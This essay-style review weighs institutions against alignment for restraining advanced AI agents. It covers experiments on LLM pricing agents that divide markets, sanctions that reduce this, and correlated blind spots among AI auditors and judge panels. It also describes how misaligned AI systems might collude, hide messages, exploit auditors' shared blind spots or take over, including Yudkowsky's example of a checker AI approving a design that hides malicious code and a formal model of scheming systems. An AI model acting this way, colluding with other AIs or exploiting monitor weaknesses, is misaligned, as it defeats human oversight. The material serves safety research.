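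Misaligned AI systems might not need to communicate to conspire. If good reasoners all converge on the same method of making decisions, each can work out that the others will join a conspiracy if it does. *A Common-Sense Case* compares them to two suspects who know each other so well that they invent the same alibi in separate rooms. A third suspect, whom they hardly know, tells a different story and looks guilty. People would be in the third suspect's position because they don't reason as the AI systems do.

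In one of Yudkowsky's examples, an AI that secretly wants staples designs microscopic machines, and people ask an AI that secretly wants paperclips to check the design. The designer hides code in it for a new superintelligence that would divide the universe between the two AIs. The checker can read the code, but people can't, so the checker approves the design.

In the compliance condition, p falls to zero because the enforcers have joined the breach. Verification also weakens the argument from property as a focal point. Assadi thinks a seizure of human property would be costly because every owner would fear being next. But an AI system would have much less to fear if it had inspected the others and found that they would respect its property whatever happened to people. C in the earlier payoff table could then fall close to zero, and each AI system would gain nearly 30 a year from the joint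 move.

Agents with different goals do have to reach this level of trust first. If twenty of them are plotting and each independently has a 5% chance of informing on the rest, perhaps for a reward, the plot stays secret only 36% of the time. This is a serious obstacle while agents cannot read one another's networks, and people can make it worse by protecting informers. The obstacle disappears if agents can verify one another's intentions before revealing the plan. Hidden messages would also make informers harder to recruit. *A Common-Sense Case* asks how people could be sure that the first secret message an AI informer decodes is not a convincing argument for joining the plot.

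The first reader to respond to *A Common-Sense Case* thought it had ignored the best reply, which is that partly aligned AI systems could unite around some shared concern for people, much as the Allies united around democracy in the Second World War. Misaligned systems want different things, so they would form a weaker coalition of convenience. This seems plausible if the partly aligned systems are at least as strong as their opponents. It doesn't require perfect alignment, but it does require developers to have had some success in aligning many systems, so it doesn't support relying on institutions alone.

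*A Common-Sense Case* treats the exotic ways of coordinating as plausible but unnecessary. Its main argument is about who gets to negotiate, which it illustrates with two colonial powers that arrive in a tribe's territory and hate each other far more than they dislike the tribe. A clever member of the tribe offers to lead one power into a trap in return for protection from the other. But the two powers meet each other much more often than either meets him. One hints at his offer to gain an advantage in another negotiation, its rival guesses the plan and makes a better offer, and the two powers divide the land between them.

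History offers exceptions, such as Siam, which stayed independent between British and French colonies, though it lost territory to both powers. It survived partly because the two powers had reason to fear each other and found a buffer state useful. If AI systems could settle their conflicts through a joint successor, they would no longer need a buffer.

A critic pointed out to Yudkowsky that prosecutors and defence lawyers share a jargon and deal with each other far more often than with any one client, yet don't band together against everyone else. The critic argued that lawyers would be worse off without the rest of humanity, and that killing everyone else would go against their values. Misaligned AI systems might lack such values, and they would lose the selfish reason to spare people once they no longer needed them.

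### 5. An agent can change the rules lawfully

An agent doesn't have to break a rule if it can get the rule changed. The manufacturer's buyer could show its manager accurate figures on how much time small approvals waste, and suggest raising the amount above which an order needs a signature. If the manager agreed, the buyer could stop splitting its orders. Making the same purchases without a signature would no longer be a breach, so p and S would both be zero, while the buyer would gain as much as before.

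One writer in an online debate argued that highly intelligent firms could take everything people own by means that are already legal, such as manipulative advertising, small print and lobbying. Another pointed out that if AI systems could vote, they might soon form a majority and pass a wealth tax of 100%. Denying them the vote would prevent that, but they could still persuade people who can vote.

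Persuasion would also weaken markets as a safeguard. Economic models usually take customers' preferences as given, so a company has to offer what customers want. If an AI system could change what customers wanted, their choices would no longer restrain it. As evidence that people are easy to persuade, one participant cited a randomised trial that reduced belief in conspiracy theories. The trial is only weak evidence, because talking people out of false beliefs is different from making them believe whatever the persuader wants.

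The same debate turned to the English enclosures, in which landowners took over common land with the help of Parliament. A defender of property rights replied that farms became more productive and that living standards eventually rose for every class. Those gains did little for villagers who lost their livelihoods and died poor. A similar change caused by AI could produce far more winners than losers simply because most of the winners would be AI systems.

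People could have their own AI advisers to read the small print and warn them about bad laws. Competing AI systems would also lobby against one another, and some would want the same laws as people do. Slow procedures help too. For example, a constitution that requires two votes a year apart gives people time to change their minds. These defences are promising as long as people can tell good advice from bad. But if an agent is still convincing after a year's reflection, the defences work only if the advisers are loyal, so people would again need AI systems that they could trust without being able to check them.

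### What the alignment-first view has to show

The five steps make a strong case against relying on institutions to restrain agents far more capable than their enforcers, but they don't show that developers can align such agents. Yudkowsky would count it as success if developers built a system that could carry out one enormous task with less than an even chance of killing over a billion people, and he thinks they are not on course to achieve even that.

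Checking alignment is difficult for the same reason as auditing behaviour: a patient misaligned agent will also pass its safety tests. Suppose 30% of candidate systems are misaligned. If every aligned system passes a test and 80% of misaligned ones do too, about 26% of the systems that pass are misaligned. Developers can try to look inside a system for signs of bad intentions, but Yudkowsky warns that training the system to remove those signs partly teaches it to hide them. The alignment-first view needs a check that a capable agent cannot defeat. Institutions could use such a check too, since their enforcers could apply it before letting an agent into a market.

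Developers would also need enough time. Yudkowsky expects five other developers to be able to destroy the world two years after the leading one can, so a careful developer gains little by waiting unless its rivals wait too. Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to halt the development of superintelligence internationally, which would require inspectors, sanctions and a way to deal with countries that refuse. Such a halt would be an institution, but it is consistent with the five steps because it would restrain people instead of superintelligent agents, and inspectors would have to outwit only companies and governments. Still, those who put alignment first also depend on institutions for as long as alignment work takes.

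In 2022, Yudkowsky thought the first aligned system would have to prevent everyone else from building a misaligned one. His example, which he said he did not recommend, was to destroy all the world's GPUs, the chips developers use to train AI. Whoever controlled a system that could do this would have power over every government. An aligned system does what its developers and users intend, and they may intend to stay in power. One critic of plans to centralise AI feared a police state under a new Stalin who had promised to protect people from bad AI.

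Even if the owner accepted a charter and a court to enforce it, the owner's system could outwit or overpower that court as easily as a rogue agent could, so the court would be just as unlikely to impose a penalty. Defenders of the alignment-first view therefore have to explain how several parties could share control of such a system before anyone switched it on, and what would stop one of them from taking it over afterwards.

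## Whether enforced rules change what AI agents do

A basic claim of the institution-first view is that an enforced penalty changes what an agent does where a written rule would not. Researchers can test this claim, although nobody can yet test whether a court could restrain a superintelligence. In 2025 and 2026, several groups put language models in charge of simulated firms or shared funds and tried to stop them from exploiting others.

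### Changing the payoffs

Pierucci and colleagues call their approach Institutional AI. It leaves an agent's preferences alone and uses penalties to make breaches unprofitable.

The idea comes from mechanism design, the branch of economics that starts with a desired outcome and looks for rules under which self-interested people would produce it. Pierucci and colleagues think better communication standards can deal with miscoordination, but not with collusion or conflict, which agents choose when they stand to gain.

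The rules take the form of a "governance graph", a public diagram of the standings an agent can have and the events that move it from one to another. The simplest graph has two standings, active and suspended, and its designer chooses only about three settings, such as the length of a suspension. But under this graph a minor pricing anomaly brings the same penalty as a blatant cartel. Adding a warning stage raises the number of settings to about nine, and adding fines as well raises it to eighteen or more. More stages can match the penalty to the offence more closely, but they make the graph harder for agents to predict and for auditors to check.

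A machine-readable manifest sets out the graph, the penalties and the evidence required. A detection program, the Oracle, compares the agents' public conduct with the manifest and opens a case when it finds a likely breach. A second program, the Controller, imposes the penalty and can make only the moves that the manifest lists. Both programs record their actions in a log that nobody can rewrite. If the manufacturer used this system, the Oracle would look for split orders in the buyer's order book without having to establish why the buyer had split them.

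### Two firms that can divide a market

Pierucci and colleagues tested the scheme in a Cournot market, a standard economic model in which firms choose how much to produce and their total output determines the price. Two firms, each run by a language model, make products A and B. One can make A for $40 a unit and B for $50, and the other has the reverse costs. Neither can make more than 100 units a round. The price of each product is $100 minus 50 cents for every unit the two firms bring to market.

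If the firms compete, each makes about 47 units of its cheaper product and 27 of the other, and earns about $1,444 a round. If each makes 60 units of its cheaper product and leaves the other product to its rival, each earns $1,800, because customers pay $70 a unit instead of about $63. But if one firm then also makes 20 units of its rival's product, its profit rises to $2,000 and the rival's falls to $1,200. Dividing the market is therefore stable only if each firm expects the other to retaliate.

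Lin and colleagues found in 2024 that language models divided such a market without exchanging messages or being told to collude. The firms divided the market in all ten reported runs with unequal costs.

Pierucci and colleagues repeated the experiment under three conditions, with 90 runs in each. The models saw the recent history of prices, output and profits, and kept notes from round to round. In the first condition, the researchers told the models only to maximise long-run profit. In the second, they added a notice that prohibited coordinating output, dividing the market and holding back production to raise prices. The notice warned that the firms' decisions might be monitored, but nothing happened to a firm that ignored it.

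The third condition added the Oracle and the Controller. The Oracle checked for firms that changed their output together or kept it unusually similar, for products dominated by one firm, and for firms that specialised too much. A first detection brought a warning without a fine. Repeat offenders lost 35% of a round's profit, then 75%, then 100%, with a minimum fine of $200. As a last resort, the Controller could shut a firm out of the market for a fixed time, such as five rounds. A firm that behaved well for two rounds earned a credit, which it could use to lower its fine by one level. Before each round, both firms read a notice on their standing and how to improve it.

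These fines were large compared with the gain from collusion, which was about $356 a round for each firm. A 35% fine on a profit of $1,800 is $630. Under the compliance condition for an agent that keeps its gain, this fine deters a firm that expects it in more than about 56% of rounds. The threshold is about 26% for the 75% fine and about 20% for the 100% fine.

### What the sanctions achieved

The researchers graded each run by how far it departed from competition. They measured specialisation (how unevenly a firm divides its output between the two products) and concentration (how far one firm dominates a product), and compared both with the levels in a competitive market with the same costs. No run was in tier 0, the grade for runs that exceeded those levels on neither measure.

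| Collusion tier | Excess specialisation | Excess concentration | No rules | Written prohibition | Enforced sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, mild | any | any | 11.1% | 11.1% | 47.8% |
| 2, moderate | over 25% | over 15% | 17.8% | 20.0% | 27.8% |
| 3, strong | over 75% | over 50% | 21.1% | 24.4% | 18.9% |
| 4, severe | over 150% | over 80% | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Mean tier | | | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |

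A run was placed in a tier if it exceeded that tier's threshold on either measure. Somewhat lower values on both measures could also put it in tier 3 or 4. A firm that competed would devote about 64% of its output to its cheaper product. Based on specialisation alone, a run reached tier 2 when a firm devoted more than 67% of its output to one product, tier 3 above 74% and tier 4 above 84%.

The written prohibition made little difference on average, while enforcement cut the number of severe cases from 45 to 5. In three of the six model configurations, the same model ran both firms (GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast or Gemini 2.5 Flash). The other three paired models from different developers. Sanctions lowered the mean tier in all six. The prohibition lowered it from 3.20 to 2.40 with Grok-4 Fast but raised it from 2.93 to 3.60 with GPT-5 Mini.

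The threat of punishment did not make most firms comply from the start. The Oracle and the Controller took action in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings and 427 fines, or nearly five fines a run. The first sanction took effect around the fifth round on average. One firm run by GPT-5 Mini had paid more than $3,000 in fines by round 25 and still had to complete two clean rounds before it could get relief. The Controller imposed only 12 suspensions and refused 244 requests for them because the coordination had not lasted long enough.

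### What the market experiment leaves open

In the experiment, the whole package of sanctions worked better than a written prohibition, but the results don't show how much of the improvement came from the fines. Both the written prohibition and the notices in the third condition included an instruction not to divide the market, but the notices also included advice to diversify and an updated report each round on the firm's standing and progress. No condition offered this feedback without the fines, so it may explain part of the result.

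It is also unclear how much customers gained. The Oracle looked for specialisation and concentration, and the researchers graded the runs on the same two measures. A firm could therefore avoid fines and improve the run's grade by making more of its expensive product, even if customers paid no less. The firms' combined profit fell from about $79,800 a run without rules to $66,800 with sanctions, but fines made up some of that drop.

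*Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) raises a related problem for such experiments. In economics, whether firms are colluding depends on how they would respond to a rival, for example by cutting prices to punish it for undercutting them. High prices or divided markets may have other causes, so the tiers are better evidence of harmful outcomes than of a secret agreement between the models.

All the firms wanted profit, which the Controller could take away. Unlike the manufacturer's buyer, none of them had a hidden goal that a fine might not affect. They also could not refuse a fine or tamper with the detector, which was a fixed program. In the terms of the alignment-first argument, the experimenters guaranteed that the enforcer could penalize any breach it detected.

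The market had only two firms, and the models were small, fast ones from 2025. More capable models might understand the penalties sooner and comply, or they might learn to stay just below the Oracle's thresholds. Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge the second possibility and want researchers to test the graphs for loopholes. They also suggest using the institution's rulings to train agents, which would make the institution part of the alignment process. Such training could teach agents to treat customers fairly, but also to avoid whatever the Oracle detects.

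### Fines that worked and fines that failed

Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, tested penalties without explaining them to the agents. Two firms run by DeepSeek-V3.1 set prices for 300 rounds. Garra's collusion index is 0 at the competitive price (about 1.47) and 1 at the price that would maximise the firms' joint profit (about 1.93).

With a prompt that told the firms to avoid anything that would undermine profitability, the index averaged 0.569. Adding a warning that the market was under observation reduced it to 0.242, but six of the seven runs still had prices above the competitive level. Garra then replaced the warning with a regulator that deducted expected damages from each firm's profit:

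π − φX.

Here π is the firm's profit before the deduction, φ is the probability of detection, which rises with prices, and X is the firm's accumulated overcharge. The index fell to 0.080, and three of the seven runs ended above the competitive price.

The firms saw only their profit after the deduction, and Garra searched their notes and found no clear sign that they had recognised a regulator. Feedback about their standing, which might partly explain the result of the Cournot experiment, therefore can't explain this one. However, the regulator was unusually well informed. It knew the competitive price, which Garra could calculate from the simulation's demand formula. It also deducted the expected penalty every round, so no firm could escape by luck. Garra calls the results exploratory because there were only seven runs for each prompt and treatment.

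The wording of the prompt mattered more than the penalty. When Garra used a prompt that encouraged experiments and mentioned that undercutting a competitor usually means selling more, the index was −0.166 without a regulator. But a firm has little reason to choose that prompt, because the other one led to higher earnings.

Fines were much less successful in another experiment. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) used a nearly identical market in which a small version of DeepSeek-R1 ran both firms. In 20 runs, the firms captured on average 44% of the extra profit they could have made by colluding perfectly. When the same model also acted as a "Warden" that could fine the firms, the figure fell only to 39%, a change much smaller than the margin of error.

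The Warden's fines may have been too small. They were generally a few percent of profits, while collusion had raised profits by about 23% above the competitive level. In the Cournot experiment, even the lowest fine took 35% of a round's profit. The Warden also had to judge the firms' conduct and choose the fines itself, whereas the Cournot Controller and Garra's regulator followed fixed formulas. The experiment doesn't show which of these differences mattered most, but it shows that appointing an AI enforcer is not enough to make penalties effective.

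### Written prohibitions

Instructing the DeepSeek-R1 firms to avoid collusion raised the average price from 1.67 to 1.90, and the firms' profits fell because they were charging more than customers would readily pay. The paper suggests that the extra instructions made the small model less rational, and reports that GPT-5.4 followed such instructions more effectively. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5-mini also responded to instructions to avoid collusion.

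This evidence goes against Pierucci and colleagues' general conclusion that written prohibitions fail when agents are trying to maximise something. In Abdullah X's experiment, a detailed written rule also eliminated forbidden transfers of a confidential file. That rule named a particular act, so an agent could easily tell whether it was about to break the rule. A ban on dividing a market is vaguer, because even a competing firm makes more of the product it can make cheaply. The notice in the Cournot experiment also told each firm to choose the output that would maximise its own profit. The notice's failure is therefore good evidence that vague prohibitions fail when they conflict with an agent's main task, but weaker evidence that written rules fail in general.

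The most effective intervention on the DeepSeek-R1 firms changed the model's internal activity directly. The researchers compared the activity before moves towards collusion with the activity before moves towards competition, then pushed it in the competitive direction while the model reasoned. The firms' share of the possible collusive profit fell from 44% to about 1%, and the average price came close to the competitive level. Pushing the activity in the opposite direction raised the share to 78%.

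A panel of seven language models read the agents' written reasoning and could not reliably distinguish the agents pushed towards collusion from those pushed towards competition. This supports the institution-first practice of judging agents by their conduct, since an overseer who relied on their explanations would have missed the difference. But the remedy that worked was closer to alignment, and the paper proposes requiring agents to pass tests of their market behaviour before firms may use them. An agent that recognised such a test could compete fairly during it and collude afterwards.

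### Changing who competes

Institutions can also discourage collusion through market design, which does not require detecting a breach. One suggestion is to require competing firms to use AI from different developers. This did not help in the Cournot experiment. Without rules, mixed pairs had an average tier of 3.22, compared with 2.98 for pairs of the same model.

Keppo and colleagues found that other differences between firms matter more. In most of their experiments, all the firms used DeepSeek-R1 models to set prices. Some agents were patient, meaning they were instructed to maximise long-term profit, while others mainly pursued immediate profit.

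| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient agent and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| Two agents with unequal access to market data | 7% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

A short-sighted seller gains more from undercutting its rival because it cares less about later retaliation. A seller that cannot see its rival's past prices may not notice being undercut, so it cannot threaten to retaliate. A difference in model size had almost no effect because the larger model tended to set the price and the smaller one followed.

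Prices also stayed near the competitive level when a language model faced a program using Q-learning, an older trial-and-error learning method. They were 2% above that level when the program had stopped learning and 8% above when it was still learning. The language model tried to establish cooperative prices, but the program could not interpret its signals.

Based on these findings, regulators could limit the data that competitors share or block mergers that leave too few sellers. The results for three sellers suggest that adding a competitor does not always lower prices. Lasting collusion did not develop among five sellers during the experiment, so sanctions may be less necessary in a market of that size than in one with two sellers.

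### When agents have to punish one another

The fines in the Cournot experiment came from outside the market. Large groups of agents might have to rely partly on their own members to punish cheating. Researchers often study this kind of punishment with a public goods game, in which each player decides how much of its money to put into a common fund that benefits everyone. The group does best if everyone contributes, but each player earns more by keeping its money and still benefiting from what the others put in. People tend to contribute more when they can pay to punish those who hold back.

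In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), the ability to punish did not increase cooperation among language models of any size tested. A model with 32 billion parameters did direct its punishments at players who had contributed little, but this did not raise contributions. How much punishment an agent received in one round had almost no connection with how much it contributed in the next.

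Punishment also creates what *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) calls a second-order dilemma. A player who punishes gives up part of its own payoff, while everyone benefits from the improved behaviour, so each player would rather leave the punishing to someone else. In the study, agents chose each round between a group that allowed punishment and one that did not. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, tended to free-ride. Better reasoning may therefore make agents less willing to enforce rules at their own expense, unless someone compensates them.

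Reputation is an easier penalty to impose, because an agent can stop dealing with a cheat. *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (2025) tested RepuNet, a system in which agents rated themselves and one another, passed on gossip and chose whether to keep their connections. The paper reports that RepuNet prevented the collapse of cooperation that otherwise occurs in groups of language-model agents.

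Reputation was less reliable in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026), which simulated markets where a seller knows more than its customer about what the customer needs. A garage, for example, can sell a driver an unnecessary repair, and a driver who never learns that it was unnecessary has no reason to leave a bad review. Language models ran both the sellers and the customers. Sellers tried to defraud customers unless the researchers had given the sellers explicit concern for others. Customers looked for low prices and did not consider whether the seller had a reason to cheat them. Fraud continued when sellers and customers met repeatedly, and reputation had mixed effects on honesty.

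## Whether AI systems that check one another fail independently

A customer who never notices a fraud cannot punish the seller, so most proposals for governing agents use several checks. The manufacturer might have three AI auditors read the buyer's orders and stop an order if any auditor objects. The second and third auditors add less if they tend to overlook the same breaches as the first.

### What a shared cause does to three checks

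Suppose each of three auditors misses 10% of breaches. If their misses are independent, the probability that all three miss a given breach is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%.

Now suppose that none of the auditors can recognise a certain kind of breach, which makes up a share c of all breaches. All three miss every breach of that kind. On the rest, each misses a share q, independently of the others. A breach then gets past all three with probability

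c + (1 − c)q³.

If a firm tests one auditor alone, it finds that the auditor misses 10% of problems. This rate equals c + (1 − c)q, where c is the share of problems that all three auditors miss together and q is the chance that each auditor independently misses any other problem. If c is 5%, q is about 5.3%, and the three auditors together miss about 5% of problems, fifty times the 0.1% they would miss if all their failures were independent. If all three are copies of one model with the same flaw, c is 10%, q is zero, and the extra auditors add nothing.

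| Share of breaches that no auditor can recognise (c) | Missed by one auditor | Missed by all of three | Missed by all of six |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| 1% | 10% | 1.07% | 1.00% |
| 5% | 10% | 5.01% | 5.00% |
| 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

The firm cannot distinguish these four cases by testing one auditor at a time. It could instead plant 1,000 test breaches and count how many get past all three. It should expect about one if the auditors fail independently and about 50 if c is 5%. But people can plant only the kinds of breach they think of, and the auditors may all miss a different kind.

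These percentages also assume that breaches occur at random. A misaligned buyer chooses its breaches. If it learns which kind the auditors can't recognise, the probability p of detecting that kind is zero, and no stake will deter it. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) makes the same point about software security, arguing that an attacker faces a uniform and predictable target when many systems rely on one model.

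### Why different models make the same mistakes

In the simplest case, the systems are copies of one model. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten copies of a model bet on the answers to 50 questions in a prediction market. The market was right 67.6% of the time, no better than a single copy alone (70.2%), because the copies tended to be right or wrong on the same questions.

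Statisticians can express this as the number of independent judges that would carry as much information. If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means identical ones, that number is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

The correlation between copies was about 0.68, so ten copies are worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. Adding more copies can't raise this above about 1.47, which is 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation.

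Using models from different companies reduces shared errors less than one might expect. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. It suggests likely causes: the companies train on much of the same public text, adjust their models with similar human ratings, and use similar network designs. Errors are probably less correlated among auditors than among forecasters, because a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction, however differently they reason.

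A model can also learn from another model's output and pick up its mistakes along with its skills. Outsiders often cannot tell when this has happened. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong. They knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models.

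### Measurements across hundreds of models

Two accurate models will agree on most questions because both are right, so researchers have to separate shared mistakes from shared correct answers. Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models got wrong. On a leaderboard with 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. On another, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice. Models from the same company or with the same basic architecture agreed more often, but so did pairs of accurate models that had neither in common.

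*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) corrects for accuracy in another way. If two models are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, both will be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so they will agree on 82% by chance. Two models with the same accuracy that actually agree on 91% are halfway between chance and full agreement, so their similarity is 0.5. The paper's measure, CAPA, follows this logic but also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for each model's confidence.

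Researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with those from other developers in its group, so that models trained from one another within a company would not distort the result. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes, and harder questions explained little of this trend.

Goel and colleagues also had nine models judge the free-text answers of 39 others without seeing the correct answers. Judges gave higher scores to models that made similar mistakes to their own, even after the researchers controlled for the judged models' accuracy. One Qwen model marked a smaller Qwen model correct 71% of the time and a Llama model 67%, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions. An AI auditor with this bias would be most lenient towards agents that resemble it.

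Correlated checks can also harm honest agents. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each used a language model to pick the top quarter of job applicants for interview. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if each firm had chosen independently at random. Some of those applicants were presumably a poor fit for the job, so not all of the difference is error. But if one AI overseer wrongly suspects an honest agent, the others may suspect it too, which makes appealing to a second overseer less useful.

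### Panels of judges in 2026

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested a panel of nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. The panel was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, and the best single model on 71.8%. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right on about 94%.

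All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Their unanimous verdicts were right only 90.9% of the time. Methods that weighted the judges by their accuracy closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's performance and that expected of independent judges. People make correlated errors too, but on the same measure Kohli's human comparison group was equivalent to 5.8 independent votes and the models to 2.2. Since Kohli deliberately included many sentences that people disagree about, some of the answers counted as shared errors by the models may be defensible readings.

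Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, used newer models and a different task, in which the models chose the better of two responses. Their main panel ran five small open-weight models with two prompts each. They also tested a panel of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, each from a different company.

| Panel | Judges | Average error correlation | Equivalent independent judges |
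|---|---|---|---|
| Ten copies of one forecasting model | 10 | 0.68 | 1.4 |
| Kohli's panel from seven families | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues' open-weight panel | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Six leading models and five open-weight models | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |

For comparison, the three auditors with a 5% shared blind spot have an error correlation of 0.47, so that example is not extreme. But good judges with highly correlated errors can still be wrong together less often than bad judges with less correlated errors. Judging by their average accuracy of 92% and their correlation, two of the leading models would both choose the wrong response about 5% of the time. The figure is about 16% for two of the open-weight models, which were right only 66% of the time on the same type of prompt. An operator should still prefer the better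 models but should not expect the third one to add much.

The last row of the table suggests that mixing leading and open-weight models can improve a panel. The two groups shared few errors (a correlation of 0.07), so mixing them doubled the number of equivalent independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. The mixed panel was the most accurate on one dataset, where its majority was right 71.3% of the time. But weaker judges also make more errors, and on the other dataset the mixed panel reached 91.5%, while the three leading models alone reached 93.3%.

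Researchers disagree about what makes the errors alike. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture* attributes the similarity to training models to give answers that people prefer. Hossain and colleagues trained three small models with one such method and found that their error correlation fell slightly, from 0.174 to 0.153. None of these studies ran the same comparison on leading models, so the cause of their much higher error correlation remains unknown.

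Relying on the average correlation alone can also mislead an operator. Hossain and colleagues describe cases in which a minority of judges share a weakness, and the average correlation can fall even as the majority verdict becomes less reliable. They recommend checking a panel against a small set of cases with trusted answers before choosing how to combine its votes. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) likewise warns against using the number of providers or model families as a measure of independence, and recommends that auditors measure how the models behave.

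### Imperfect independence can still be useful

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system uses the majority result. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers at two universities each write a missile-defence program from the same specification. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

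Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI systems. They requested 69 versions, using five agent products, 23 models and three programming languages, and kept the 48 that passed an initial test. On a million random inputs, two or more versions failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if they failed independently. Many of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification, so a clearer specification might have prevented them.

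The average version failed 387 times. When the researchers took a majority vote within every possible group of three versions, the average fell to 131 failures, and 11,844 of the 17,296 groups never failed. Fully independent versions with the same average failure rate would have produced less than one failure per group. Voting was therefore worthwhile, but far less effective than it would have been with independent versions. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* reports a similar finding by Nogueira and colleagues, in which a majority vote of five models achieved less than half the improvement expected from independent models.

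The manufacturer can do better by choosing checks that work in different ways. A simple program can add up orders by supplier, an AI auditor can read the correspondence, and a clerk can count the parts in the warehouse. A weakness in the AI auditor is unlikely to affect the clerk's count. All three will still miss a breach that the firm's rules don't define, just as the coding agents made errors where their shared specification was ambiguous.

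### When training makes many systems misaligned at once

The studies of shared errors tested honest mistakes, because the judges had no reason to lie. If developers use similar training methods, those methods might also lead their systems to acquire bad goals. *Homogeneity vs heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios* argues that when advanced systems are very alike, the alignment of the first one largely determines the alignment of those that follow. Readers of the essay questioned whether similar training would produce similar goals. One expected developers to share learning algorithms but end up with quite different trained models.

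*Ensuring safety in mixed deployment 1* gives a simple model of this risk. With probability s, the common training process produces schemers, systems that hide their real goals and would seize power if they could. Each system departs from the common result with probability ε, independently of the others. If every system schemes, they take over with probability K. If only a share x do, the probability is K times x to the power η, so a high η means that a takeover needs most of the systems. With many systems, the overall risk is

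K[s(1 − ε)^η + (1 − s)ε^η].

If s is 0.2 and all systems turn out alike, ε is zero and the risk is 0.2K, whatever the value of η. If developers vary their training enough to raise ε to 0.1, the effect depends on η. When η is 3, the risk falls to about 0.15K, because some systems will probably stay honest even when the common method fails. When η is 1, the risk rises to 0.26K, because variety also puts a few schemers into a population that would otherwise have had none. Diversity therefore helps when honest systems can stop a minority of bad ones, but is harmful when a few bad systems can do serious damage by themselves. Lowering s through better alignment helps in both examples.

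### Drexler's conditions for preventing collusion

Auditors that share a blind spot can all miss the same breach without bad intentions or contact with one another, whereas in collusion at least some of them recognise the breach and let it pass. According to *Colosseum* (2026), an auditor measuring collusion needs a clear statement of the agents' intended objective and a way to work out how the result would have changed if some agents had acted differently. Without that comparison, the auditor may mistake a coincidence for collusion.

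Models from different developers still colluded in the Cournot experiment. Proponents of the alignment-first view expect the same of far more capable systems that are meant to police one another. Drexler disputed this in 2022 and again in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025). He argued that whether such systems collude depends on how people arrange them, and that the arrangements that discourage collusion are also good engineering.

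| Collusion is easier when | Collusion is harder when | How an operator could arrange this |
|---|---|---|
| few systems take part | many take part | ask several systems for proposals and several others for criticism |
| it works even if some refuse | one refusal ruins it | let any single critic stop a plan |
| they have similar histories and aims | they differ, or have opposing aims | train them differently and reward critics for finding faults |
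| they communicate freely | they have few channels | send only the plan to the critics |
| they meet repeatedly and see one another's actions | each makes a single decision | use fixed models that keep no memory between jobs |
| all of them know the situation | they lack that knowledge | give each only the information its task requires |

In the drug example, a proposer trying to slip in a dangerous molecule would have to count on every critic to stay silent. It could not talk to them beforehand or return a favour later, and each critic would earn a reward for reporting the fault. Drexler believes even a selfish superintelligent system would recognise this as a bad bet.

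Drexler wants to refute the claim that superintelligent systems will always collude. One workable arrangement would be enough, so examples of arrangements in which they would collude do not refute his argument. One reader replied that developers have to decide which approach is most likely to succeed, so it matters how common the workable arrangements are and whether anyone knows how to build them. Drexler agreed that developers must weigh such considerations, but thought that separate systems could complement work on alignment instead of competing with it. He also describes the checks as using whatever imperfect alignment the individual systems have, so he does not assume that every component is hostile.

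### Objections to Drexler's argument

Yudkowsky replied with his argument that twenty superintelligences would cooperate, and added that they might find a way nobody had thought of. Drexler answered that dismissing a promising approach requires something close to a theorem, not a general appeal to intelligence. Each places the burden of proof on the other. Yudkowsky's standard seems safer for deciding whether to switch the systems on, since a mistake could be irreversible, while Drexler's is more appropriate for deciding whether the idea is worth researching.

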